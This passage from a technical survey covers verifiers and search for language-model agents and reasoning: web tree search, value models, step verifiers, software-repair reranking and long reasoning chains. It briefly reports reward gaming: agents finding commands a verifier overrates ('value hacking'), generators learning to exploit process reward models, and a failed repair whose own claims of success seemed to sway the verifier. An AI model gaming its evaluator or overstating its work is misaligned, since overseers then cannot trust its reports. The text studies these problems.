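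This matters when an action can't be undone. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes eight attempts to book a plane ticket so that an ORM can pick the best. If the tickets are non-refundable, the user has paid for eight. The researchers conclude that ORMs can't be used this way on the web at all, which is too broad, since looking up a ticket's price eight times does no harm.

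Labels are also scarcer than in arithmetic. A software agent may run dozens of commands before the tests show whether its repair works, and a single pass or fail gives little information about which command was the mistake.

### Searching through web pages

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, ran a best-first search on working websites from two benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of popular sites, and VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that require the agent to understand images. The program can reset the sites because they are private copies. The search keeps a list of pages to explore, starting with only the current page.

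1. The program visits the page with the highest priority on the list.
2. The verifier scores the page, and the program remembers it if the score is the best so far.
3. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, or the program has scored 20 pages, the search ends and the agent goes to the best page found.
4. Otherwise, unless the page is already at the depth limit of five, the generator proposes five actions. The program adds the resulting pages to the list, with the current page's score as their priority.
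5. The program repeats from 1.

The agent can then search again from its new page, but it stops after five actions in total. The table shows an invented search for the cheapest red car on a classified-ads site.

| Visit | Page | Priority | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home | – | 0.40 |
| 2 | Home, cars | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Home, cars, newest first | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 4 | Home, cars, cheapest first | 0.55 | 0.70 |
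| 5 | Home, cars, cheapest first, first red car | 0.70 | 0.95 |

After the third visit, the program has to return to the list of cars. The browser's back button can lose typed text and the position on the page, so the program resets the site and repeats the earlier actions. If 20 pages are each five actions from the start, visiting them all takes 100 actions. The program gives each new page its parent's score as a temporary priority because scoring every one immediately would require even more backtracking.

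The verifier is GPT-4o with a prompt, not a trained PRM. Its input is the task, screenshots, earlier actions and the page's URL. It outputs 1 if the agent has succeeded, 0.5 if it has not succeeded but is on the right track, and 0 if it has failed. The program averages 20 of these scores. The average isn't a probability of success, because a page scored 0.5 all twenty times gets the same average as a page scored 1 ten times and 0 ten times, although the second page is much more likely to be the goal.

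| Generator | Benchmark | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | VisualWebArena | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | VisualWebArena | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | WebArena | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | WebArena | 7.6% | 10.1% |

The agents without search also stopped after five actions, but that limit doesn't explain their low scores, since GPT-4o solved only 19.8% of VisualWebArena tasks even with 30 actions. The results are now mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, the paper's comparison included an agent with a better-designed view of the page that beat search on WebArena, solving 45.7% of tasks without tree search.

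On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, Koh and colleagues compared the search with reranking complete attempts, using the same verifier for both. Reranking levelled off at about 30% with seven attempts. The search reached 32.0% with a limit of five pages, which took about as much compute as five attempts, and 37.0% with a limit of 20. At similar compute, the search solved only about four more tasks, but it kept improving with a larger budget.

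Better scores helped the search considerably. It solved 28.5% of the tasks with one GPT-4o judgement per page, 37.0% with the average of 20, and 43.5% with the benchmark's own success signal as the verifier. That signal shows only whether the agent has finished, so a verifier that also measured progress might do better. Still, most of the failures with GPT-4o as verifier probably had a cause other than poor scores, such as the depth limit or a generator that never proposed the right action.

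The search can require up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent that acts without searching. Kim and colleagues estimate that running GPT-4o tree search on all of WebArena costs about $14,000, or $17 per task.

### Learning page values from what happens next

A small trained verifier can replace most of those expensive judgements. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, train one without human examples or any record of which attempts succeeded. Their method, self-taught lookahead, works as follows:

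1. The agent explores a site, and an untrained value model scores the pages it reaches.
2. For each page, the program looks at the pages one action further on and finds the one with the highest score.
3. It multiplies that score by a discount factor γ and uses the result as the page's new target value.
4. It writes a training example containing the best action, the page that action led to, the reason for that page's score and the target value.
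5. It fine-tunes the value model on these examples.

Suppose the value model gives a page 0.40 and the three pages after it 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50. With γ = 0.9, the page's new target is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. The trained model learns to predict the best next action and its result before giving a score, so it can take the next page into account without visiting it. This helps with buttons whose effects aren't obvious, such as an X that might close a window or cancel an order.

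The method learns how the site behaves from real observations, but its success scores still come from the untrained model. If that model overrates a kind of page, taking the highest score among the next pages will tend to pass the error back to earlier pages.

The researchers tested the method on WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent has to buy an item that matches a description. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,500 examples from 50 tasks. At each step, the agent took the proposed action with the highest value, with no tree search. The table shows success rates on 500 other tasks.

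| Verifier | GPT-3.5 Turbo as generator | GPT-4o as generator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 26.4% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-taught | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 40.8% |

With GPT-4o as the generator, the trained 8B verifier did practically as well as GPT-4o itself. A reasoning model of the same size, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, did no better as a verifier than the untrained Llama. These figures measure coverage over three attempts, so a shopper who lets the agent buy only once would see a lower success rate.

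Mendes and Ritter also compared their method with an earlier tree search that used the true rewards. On 50 tasks, the self-taught verifier solved 23 and the tree search 19, at a cost 37 times lower. A four-task difference is too small to establish that the verifier is more accurate, but the saving matters even if the two are equally good. Repeating the training did not help on WebShop, because the model had trouble predicting more than one action ahead. An agent trained with real rewards did better still, at 50.5%.

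### Judging an action before taking it

Web-Shepherd, the PRM that Kim and colleagues built, scores proposed actions before the agent takes any of them. It first turns the user's request into a checklist, usually of three to five goals. For each proposed action, it writes a short assessment and then estimates whether each goal is complete, in progress or not met. The action's score is:

- average over the checklist of Pr(complete) + 0.5 × Pr(in progress)

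If the two terms add up to 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 and 0 for four goals, the action scores their average, 0.375. The checklist gives the verifier a consistent measure of progress, so filtering by colour and then by price counts the same as filtering in the reverse order.

The team trained versions with 3B and 8B parameters on about 40,000 pairs, each containing a human expert's action and a rejected alternative. They tested both versions on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 corrected WebArena tasks. At each step, the generator proposed five actions and the agent took the one with the highest score.

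| Verifier | Tasks solved, GPT-4o-mini as generator | Tasks solved, GPT-4o as generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 52 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 40 | 44 |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 53 | 61 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 57 | 65 |

The 8B version raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 23.6% to 34.5%, slightly above the 31.5% that GPT-4o achieved without a verifier. But using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier lowered GPT-4o's rate to 26.7%. When GPT-4o-mini verified its own actions without a checklist, its success rate fell to 15.8%. A weak verifier is more dangerous here than in a vote over finished solutions, because the agent acts on the verifier's choice at every step.

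Agreement with the expert predicted these results only roughly. The 8B version ranked the expert's action first at every step in 85% of the WebArena test tasks, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. Every score on that test is a multiple of 5%, so it probably contains only 20 tasks. An action can also be good without matching the expert's. The researchers tried to remove valid alternatives from the rejected actions in the training data, but simple rules can't catch them all.

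An agent can also use the verifier's written assessment to correct its actions midway through a task. In another experiment, when an action scored lower than the previous one, GPT-4o-mini read the assessment and revised the action before taking it. This raised the number of tasks solved from 39 to 46, fewer than the 57 it solved by choosing among five actions. The gain is small but encouraging, because earlier work by some of the same researchers had found such feedback useless or harmful.

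Some errors come from judging an action without seeing its result. Web-Shepherd gave a low score to scrolling down a page when the information the agent needed was just below the visible part. It also sometimes wrote checklists that required features a site didn't have, such as a filter, so no action could complete the goal.

### Software agents that can't go back

Software tasks seem better suited to search than shopping tasks do, since nothing the agent does in an isolated copy of the code affects anyone else. But the copy may be hard to restore. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) calls an environment non-serializable if a program can't save its state and reload it later. The paper's main example is a Docker container, an isolated environment in which the agent edits and runs code.

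Tools for saving a running container can lose shared memory or break the links between background processes. Replaying the commands in a new container is slow if they include long compilations or tests. It may also produce a different state, since results can depend on the time, outside systems or the order in which processes run. The researchers suggest that banning background processes and detecting when a replay diverges could make replay more reliable.

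One-step lookahead and trajectory selection never return to an earlier state. In one-step lookahead, the generator proposes K commands, the verifier estimates the action value of each, and the agent runs only the best one. The name comes from reinforcement learning. Unlike the lookahead searches described earlier, this method doesn't write or run any later steps. Trajectory selection applies best-of-N to agents. The agent makes N complete attempts in separate containers, and the verifier picks one.

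The verifier was a 70B Llama model trained on 80,000 successful and unsuccessful attempts to fix real bugs. The training target for each action combined the attempt's final result with the verifier's own estimates at later steps. This worked better than using the final result alone, which is a noisy label for a single action.

The table shows results on 50 of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The Qwen agent is a 72B model that the team fine-tuned for this work.

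| Method | Qwen agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Best of 4 commands at each step | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of 5 attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The methods work well together because choosing commands makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and choosing among attempts helps when one fails anyway. With ten attempts instead of five, the Qwen agent reached 37.6% by choosing among attempts alone and 44.1% with both methods. On all 500 tasks, the combination reached 40.8% even with a larger budget of eight commands per step and 15 attempts, so the 50 tasks may have been slightly easier than the rest.

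All of these results used some extra computation. If an attempt ended without a submitted repair, for instance because the agent reached its text limit, the program restarted it up to ten times. These restarts alone raised the Qwen agent's score from 16.2% to 22.8%.

Choosing among more than eight commands brought no further benefit. Guidance also raised the verifier's average scores for failed attempts, which the researchers call value hacking. The agent was finding commands that the verifier overrated, much as best-of-N does in a large pool. The researchers suggest retraining the verifier on these failures.

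Zainullina and colleagues say one-step lookahead adds little compute because it increases only the number of tokens the generator writes, while most of an agent's compute goes to reading its long history. This reasoning leaves out the verifier, which has to score K commands, each with the same history. A system can process the shared history once and reuse the result, but it still has to run a 70B verifier alongside a 72B generator.

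### Combining tests with a learned score

A finished repair is easier to judge than a single command because a program can run it. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to choose among 26 attempts by a 32B agent on SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt succeeded on 34.4% of the tasks, and at least one of the 26 succeeded on 64.4%.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
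| Learned score alone | 42.8% |
| Tests and learned score | 51.0% |

The tests include the project's existing ones, which check that a repair hasn't broken anything, and new ones that another agent writes to reproduce the bug. The learned verifier is a 14B model that reads the whole attempt and gives the probability that it succeeded. To combine them, the program keeps only the n attempts with the highest learned scores. It discards any whose results on the existing tests are not the best among these, and ranks the rest by:

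- number of new tests passed + learned score

The learned score is at most 1, so after the shortlist it mainly breaks ties between repairs that pass the same number of tests. In this invented example, n is 3 and the four repairs do equally well on the existing tests.

| Repair | Learned score | New tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 6 | 6.92 |
| B | 0.85 | 8 | 8.85 |
| C | 0.70 | 8 | 8.70 |
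| D | 0.10 | 9 | Not on the shortlist |

The learned score alone would pick A, the tests alone would pick D, and the combination picks B.

Tests need this help because many don't distinguish correct repairs from incorrect ones. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect repairs. Some tests were also "toxic", meaning they passed a wrong repair and failed a correct one. These were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests on some problems. The shortlist limits their effect, and adding it raised accuracy from 49.8% to 51.0%.

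The learned verifier has a different weakness, which is that it may rely too much on what the agent writes while working. In one failed attempt, the text that most influenced its favourable verdict seemed to be the agent's own claims that the repair worked. Jain and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when the verifier was given only the final repair, and they take this as a sign of over-reliance. But the full record also includes the results of commands and tests, which are legitimate evidence, so the fall doesn't prove that the agent's claims misled the verifier.

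More testing can be a better use of compute than more attempts. Going from 16 to 21 attempts raised the combined method's success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%. The extra test runs also usually take less compute. The difference is about four or five tasks out of 500, though, and even with 26 attempts, the combined method failed to choose a correct repair that was among them on more than 13% of the tasks.

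### Reranking the attempts of stronger agents

Reranking still helped when the agents were much better. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a verifier that reads a complete attempt and estimates whether it solved the task, without running anything. It has 30B parameters, of which 3B are active at a time. Using it to choose from 32 attempts on SWE-bench Verified raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. In both cases, this eliminated between a fifth and a quarter of the failures.

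Verifiers trained on more than 20,000 attempts generally improved as the pool of attempts to choose from grew, while some of those trained on fewer than 5,000 got worse. The researchers attribute the decline to larger pools being more likely to contain an unfamiliar attempt that the verifier overrates. Agents produce long and varied records, so a verifier may need more training data for agent tasks than for mathematics.

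All these software results use SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI dropped as a measure of coding ability in February 2026 after an audit found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

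Comparisons between methods that rerank the same attempts are more reliable than absolute scores, since every method faces the same faulty tests. The benchmark could still underrate a verifier that judges repairs more accurately than the tests do, because it counts a correct repair as a mistake when a faulty test rejects it.

### Testing step verifiers for tool use

Most step benchmarks contain written solutions, not actions. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers for agents that call tools such as calendars, databases and file systems. Each of the 984 test cases contains the agent's history, descriptions of the tools and two possible next actions. The verifier has to pick the right action, so guessing would score 50%.

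The cases come from four existing benchmarks, and the team created the wrong actions in two ways. For some cases, they followed a correct sequence of actions up to some step and let a model propose a different action there. For others, they let an agent run until it failed, then had a language model find the first wrong action and write a corrected one. The first method isolates a single mistake, while the second is closer to how agents fail in practice. Three language models then voted on whether the supposedly right action was better, and people checked some of the split votes. In a sample of 100 cases, people agreed with the models' verdicts 96% of the time.

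In one case, the user asks the agent to copy some files into a folder. In the wrong action, the agent gives the files' full paths, which would work on many computers. But this copy tool accepts only files in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. The agent understood the request but ignored a rule of the tool.

| Verifier | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
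| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3% | 33.6% | 53.0% | 57.7% | 50.9% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 52.0% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

PRMs for mathematics and web browsing did no better than guessing on average, so developers can't assume that a verifier trained on one kind of action will work on another. ToolPRM-GRPO, a Qwen3-4B model trained with reinforcement learning, has the highest average. Its lead comes entirely from BFCL, and its training data included other cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox. Without BFCL, it averages 76.0%, compared with 84.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 84.5% for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning greatly improved its score on GTA, which was not in its training data, while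 training the model to copy the right choices instead lowered its GTA score from 63.5% to 38.1%.

The BFCL results are hard to interpret. Large models scored below 50% on a choice between two actions, which suggests they consistently preferred the action labelled wrong. They may have overlooked rules like the one about copying files, or some labels may be wrong. The low scores are especially odd because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were two of the three models that checked the labels, and that role should have favoured them.

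Li and colleagues also used several of these verifiers to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. Verifiers with higher benchmark scores produced larger gains, and those that scored below 50% often made the agent worse. GTA and BFCL had also supplied some of the cases used to score the verifiers, so the scores may predict performance on other tools less well.

### Where to put the verifier

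Tree search makes sense in a sandbox that the program can reset quickly and exactly, and from which no action reaches the outside world. A private copy of a website or a small program without background processes would qualify. The search can then use state values, which account for the results of actions. If the agent will later repeat the successful actions on the real site, it has to check that each page matches the one in the sandbox, because prices, stock and layouts change.

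Reranking complete attempts suits tasks where each attempt can start in a fresh copy of the environment but the search can't branch from the middle of an attempt. Most software repair fits this description. Attempts can run in parallel, and the final choice can use tests as well as a learned score. Using a verifier to choose among a few commands at each step also helps if the verifier was trained on attempts by similar agents.

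On a live account, the agent may have only one chance, so the verifier has to judge each action before the agent takes it. For ordinary clicks, the verifier can choose among several proposed actions, as Web-Shepherd does. For payments, deletions and messages, a veto is safer. The agent proposes one action, and the program blocks it if the verifier's score is too low or a fixed rule forbids it. Koh and colleagues suggest using a classifier to recognise destructive actions and rules to keep agents off certain pages.

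A verifier should be able to veto only a few actions. If it wrongly blocks 5% of safe actions and checks all 30 actions in a task, it will interrupt a faultless agent in 79% of tasks. If it checks only the two actions that can't be undone, that falls to about 10%. The program can send a blocked action to the user for approval instead of ending the task.

A verifier that reranks well may still be unsuitable for vetoing actions. Reranking only requires the right order within a task, while a veto compares every score with the same threshold. Shum and colleagues found two verifiers that improved reranking by similar amounts (4.7 and 4.5 points), although one was about three times better calibrated. The less calibrated verifier often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones, so no threshold would have separated them well. Developers therefore need to test a veto separately,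 by counting the harmful actions it misses and the safe ones it blocks.

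## Guided search compared with longer single reasoning chains

A reasoning model looks for its own mistakes as it writes, so a developer could let it generate a longer chain of reasoning instead of using a separate verifier like those described so far for mathematics and agents. Snell and colleagues tested an early form of this choice with a generator that they had to train specially to revise its answers.

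### What a fair test holds equal

Suppose the budget is 32,000 tokens. The generator can write 32 solutions of 1,000 tokens for a verifier to rank, or one chain of 32,000 tokens with whatever checks and fresh starts it chooses to include. A fair test gives both sides the same:

- base model, because a stronger one may win with either method
- training, because learning to write long chains can also improve a model's first attempts
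- total tokens, including those in steps that the search deletes
- allowance for the verifier, which may use more compute than the generator if it writes out its checks
- waiting time, or at least a record of it. At 50 tokens a second, the long chain takes nearly 11 minutes, while 32 short solutions written side by side take 20 seconds plus the time for scoring.

Training is the hardest of these to match. *First Try Matters* (2025) splits long chains at the model's first candidate answer and counts everything after that as reflection. It finds that training on chains with a lot of reflection makes the first candidate right more often, but doesn't teach the model to correct a wrong one. The split can't detect mistakes the model fixes before its first candidate. A trained model may therefore beat an untrained one mostly because its first candidate is right more often, even if its chains are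 also longer.

Some tests of tree search exclude long reasoning chains. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) allows 10,000 to 30,000 output tokens per problem and switches off the reasoning mode of its generator, Qwen3-32B, because that mode would use up much of the budget. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (2026) points out that small budgets are also a problem for tree search, which needs many samples before its value estimates become meaningful and may run out of tokens before it finishes a single solution.

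### DeepSeek's failed attempts

The best-known report against PRMs is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name. The report is part of a short account of methods that failed early in development.

The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. Models may label steps poorly, and people can't label enough of them. The developers also argue that a generator trained against a PRM's scores will inevitably learn to exploit them. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes compute and complicates the whole process.

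The team also tried Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The generator divided its answers into tagged parts, and a value model guided the search through them. The team then trained both models on the results and repeated the process. Because text allows far more continuations than a chess position allows moves, the team capped the number of extensions at each point, but the search could then get stuck on a poor line of reasoning. The value model was also hard to train, which made it difficult for the generator to keep improving.

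Most of this concerns training. The same account acknowledges that PRMs are good at reranking solutions and can help guide a search, and that MCTS can improve answers at inference time with a pre-trained value model. Its objection is that PRMs add too little to large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the overhead. The difficulty of defining and labelling steps also affects guided search, because someone has to train the PRM. Exploitation is still possible at inference, but in a weaker form. The generator learns nothing from the scores, but a wide search can find solutions that the PRM overrates.

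The account gives no accuracy figures, so readers can't tell how far short the two methods fell. Other teams have had more success with search during training. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) names two projects, ReST-MCTS and rStar-Math, that use tree search to improve both the generator and the reward model over repeated rounds. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) still lists compute and reward model quality as the main bottlenecks.

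DeepSeek also compared R1's long chains with voting over short solutions. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A vote over 16 GPT-4o solutions used more tokens than one R1 chain and hardly improved its score. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 solutions raised GPT-4o from 9.3% to 13.4%, while a single R1 chain reached 79.8%.

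The developers attribute the gap to the samples being independent and so unable to build on one another. But the two generators, R1 and GPT-4o, differ in much more than answer length. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base as R1, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024 with one attempt. That is 30 points above GPT-4o, which trails R1 by about 70, so a vote over V3's answers would have been a fairer baseline.

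R1 has one clear advantage over a fixed number of samples because it adjusts the length of its reasoning to a problem's difficulty, without a pilot to measure that difficulty. It used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on simple contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

Long chains and sampling also work together. Voting raised R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%, which is 26 of the 30 problems. At least one of 64 chains was right on 27 problems, so even a perfect verifier choosing among them could have solved only one more than voting did.

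### Making a model think for longer

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a simple way to lengthen a reasoning chain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. Whenever the fine-tuned model tries to stop thinking at test time, they can replace its end-of-thinking marker with the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. They can also insert the marker early to cut a chain short. They call both techniques budget forcing.

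The model solved 15 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with no added "Wait", 16 with two, and 17 (56.7%) at the best setting. Accuracy levelled off at about six additions, and suppressing the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Voting over as many as 64 answers from the original Qwen model never matched the fine-tuned model with budget forcing, and the researchers take this as support for their view that sequential thinking is more effective than parallel sampling. However, the comparison doesn't hold training equal, since fine-tuning alone raised the score from 26.7% to 50.0% before budget forcing was applied.

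A second experiment used the fine-tuned model on both sides. REBASE, the search that gives better partial solutions more continuations, kept 16 paths and ended with a vote. As the number of thinking tokens grew, it improved more than a plain vote over 16 chains and more than longer single chains did. This is the most direct evidence for guided search over longer thinking, but it has three weaknesses:

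- The token counts leave out the work of the PRM, which at 34 billion parameters is slightly larger than the generator.
- The longest single chains ran out of room. When the prompt allowed up to 512 steps, the model exceeded its context window, the most text it can handle at once, on 12 of the 30 problems.
- The researchers lengthened these chains by prompting for more steps instead of using budget forcing. In their own comparison of the two on AIME 2024, step prompting reached at most 36.7%.

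A long chain may also be a sign of trouble. Muennighoff and colleagues resampled each answer until its thoughts fitted under a chosen limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that short chains are often the ones that started on the right track, while long ones contain more mistakes and backtracking. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) uses this pattern in a voting rule:

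- score of an answer = number of votes / log(length of the solutions that gave it)

The voting rule scores each answer by dividing its number of votes by the natural log of its chains' length in tokens. If five chains of 20,000 tokens give one answer and four chains of 2,000 tokens give another, the scores are 0.50 and 0.53, so the second answer wins. In tests with 16 solutions per problem from three reasoning models, the rule did better than ordinary voting, especially on AIME.

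Asking a model to revise a finished answer is another way to use more tokens in sequence. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that majority voting did better than both revision and best-of-N on MATH, AIME and GPQA, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The paper's curves for the revision methods are noisy because they come from single runs, a limit set by the compute those methods need.

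### When a later line repairs the mistake

Many PRMs learn from labels that stay wrong after the first error, as in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, which suits short solutions better than long chains. Suppose a reasoning model works on the cookie problem from the beginning, with invented values:

| Line | Label for the solution so far | Chance of ending at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four batches make 8 dozen cookies. | Right | 0.95 |
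| 2. A dozen is 10, so that is 80 cookies. | Wrong | 0.70 |
| 3. Wait, a dozen is 12, so it is 96. | Wrong | 0.98 |
| 4. 96 cookies among 16 people is 6 each. | Wrong | 0.99 |

A PRM that perfectly learned these labels would reject the solution from line 2 onwards, although its answer is right. A PRM that judges each line separately would accept lines 3 and 4, but ranking by the lowest score or the product would still penalize the solution for line 2. A value function's score can recover after line 2 if the function learned from a generator that repairs its mistakes. If it learned from a generator that seldom does, it will have learned that a line like the second nearly always leads to a wrong answer.

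Automatic labels can err in the other direction. The usual method labels a step by how often continuations from it succeed, so a wrong step gets a good label if the continuations keep correcting it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses this by having a language model read each successful continuation and check whether it explicitly reverses the step. If four of eight continuations succeed but three of those four reverse the step, only one success still supports it.

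Whether this correction helps depends on how the scores will be used. It makes the label a better measure of correctness, but a path with a mistake that the generator usually repairs may be worth keeping during a search. In that case, the uncorrected label is closer to the value that should guide the search.

### Scoring long chains in blocks

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid defining steps at all. They built their value model from chains by the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, smaller models that learned from R1's output:

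1. For each of about 50,000 mathematics problems, models of four sizes wrote 14 chains in total.
2. The program cut each chain at four random places, and the 1.5B model finished it from each cut.
3. The program labelled each of the 56 results as right, wrong or unfinished at the length limit.
4. A separate 1.5B value model learned to predict that label at every token after the cut.

The value is the predicted probability of "right". The team removed problems on which all 56 continuations failed, leaving about 45,000 problems and 2.5 million examples. Labelling every line of every chain by repeated sampling would have taken far more continuations, because a long chain can have many lines.

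The method is a beam search over blocks of 4,096 tokens. It generates two continuations of each surviving path, keeps the better half of all candidates, and ends with a weighted vote. For larger budgets, it divides the paths into separate groups, as diverse verifier tree search does. Finished answers averaged 11,219 tokens, so the search stops for scoring only about three times per answer, and the value model uses well under 1% of the computation.

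The tests covered the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and of HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students. Each edition had 30 problems. The table shows average accuracy.

| Generator | Chains | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| 7B | 128 | 50.5% | – | 56.4% |
| 14B | 64 | 59.6% | – | 61.0% |

(The abstract gives the 45.7% for a budget of 64, but the detailed results give it for 256.)

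With the 1.5B generator, more than half of the improvement over majority voting came from using the value model to weight the final vote. Guiding the chains added another 2.5 points, or three problems out of 120. Scoring partial chains helped, because accuracy was lower when the program chose blocks at random and kept the same final vote. Guidance did not bring the same benefit when the search returned the single highest-scoring answer instead of taking a weighted vote.

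Some of the gain may come from more chains finishing within the length limit. As many as half of the 1.5B model's unguided answers hit that limit, and the value model was trained to count unfinished chains as failures. Answers produced with search were about 12% shorter on average.

Search guided by ordinary PRMs was barely more accurate than weighted voting with the same generator. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, search reached 40.2% and voting 39.8%. With Math-Shepherd's PRM, search reached 41.6% and voting 41.2%. Wang and colleagues think the generator's chains are too unlike the PRMs' training data. Their own value model seems to have the same problem with stronger generators. With the 14B generator, the lead of value-guided search over voting shrank to less than two problems, and on AIME 2025 search scored 59.6% while plain voting scored 67.0%.

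All of these comparisons are between guided and unguided long chains, so they don't test search against a longer chain. But the search results can be compared with a single chain from the 32B model in the same family, which averaged 54.4%. The 1.5B model with search scored almost 9 points lower, although its 256 chains take about 12 times as much computation if all chains are equally long. The 7B model with search scored 2 points higher than the 32B model's single chain, using about 28 times the computation. Search could still make sense on hardware without enough memory for the larger model.

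### Charging for every call

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, counted the dollar cost of every model call, including those for selection and critique. They tested five inexpensive reasoning models on 350 tasks. A single attempt could already use up to 131,072 tokens on a mathematics or programming problem, so the experiment asks what to do after one long chain. The options were:

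- two attempts, with a majority vote in mathematics or a run of the problem's public examples in programming
- three attempts, after which the same model reads them all and picks one
- one attempt, followed by a critique and a revision by the same model

On agent tasks, the model drafted several plans and carried out only one, or reviewed its own work after every two turns. The table shows the average percentage-point change from a single attempt. Only two models reviewed their work this way, because the others' context windows were too small.

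| Tasks | Two attempts | Three attempts and a judge | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming (100) | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows (160) | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Terminal tasks (30) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The two-attempt result in mathematics is weak evidence about voting, because a tie goes to the first answer. The 8.6-point drop in programming occurred mostly because the judge often returned no usable verdict, in which case the system submitted nothing. Submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Using the public examples instead of the judge to choose among the same three programs gave a gain of 6.8 points and used less compute.

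In mathematics, the judge was barely better than voting. On the same 292 sets of three answers, the judge picked a correct answer from 186 sets, with the first available answer as a fallback, and voting did so from 182. The difference could be due to chance, and voting cost 12–21% less.

Revision rarely fixed a failed attempt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the five models in mathematics, solved two more problems by revising. It corrected one wrong answer and supplied one answer where its first attempt had produced none. On app workflows, reviewing its own work reduced the number of tasks the same model completed from 78 to 55.

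Each method had the same token limit, but actual spending differed. Flash solved 52 of the 60 mathematics problems with three attempts and a judge, at $0.176 per problem, and 48 with revision, at $0.096 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 57 with one attempt, at $0.103 per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, Flash's three attempts would have cost slightly less than the single Opus attempt.

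Yang and colleagues didn't test a PRM, so their results don't settle whether a good step verifier would have done better than the judge. The results do show that models that already write long chains may gain little from criticising their answers afterwards.

### When reflection beats fresh attempts

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that once independent sampling has solved the easy problems, solving each further problem often takes exponentially more compute. A single chain that learns from its failures might avoid this growth in compute. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) work out when it would in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*.

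In their model, a chain consists of repeated attempts at a problem. After each failure, the generator names one step as wrong, and it becomes less likely to take that step again:

- new logit of a step = original logit − η × (number of times the generator has named it as wrong)

A logit is the number from which a model calculates the probability of a continuation. With η = 1, the step's odds are divided by about 2.7 each time it is named. If the wrong step starts with a 90% chance and the right one has 10%, naming the wrong step three times lowers its chance to 31%.

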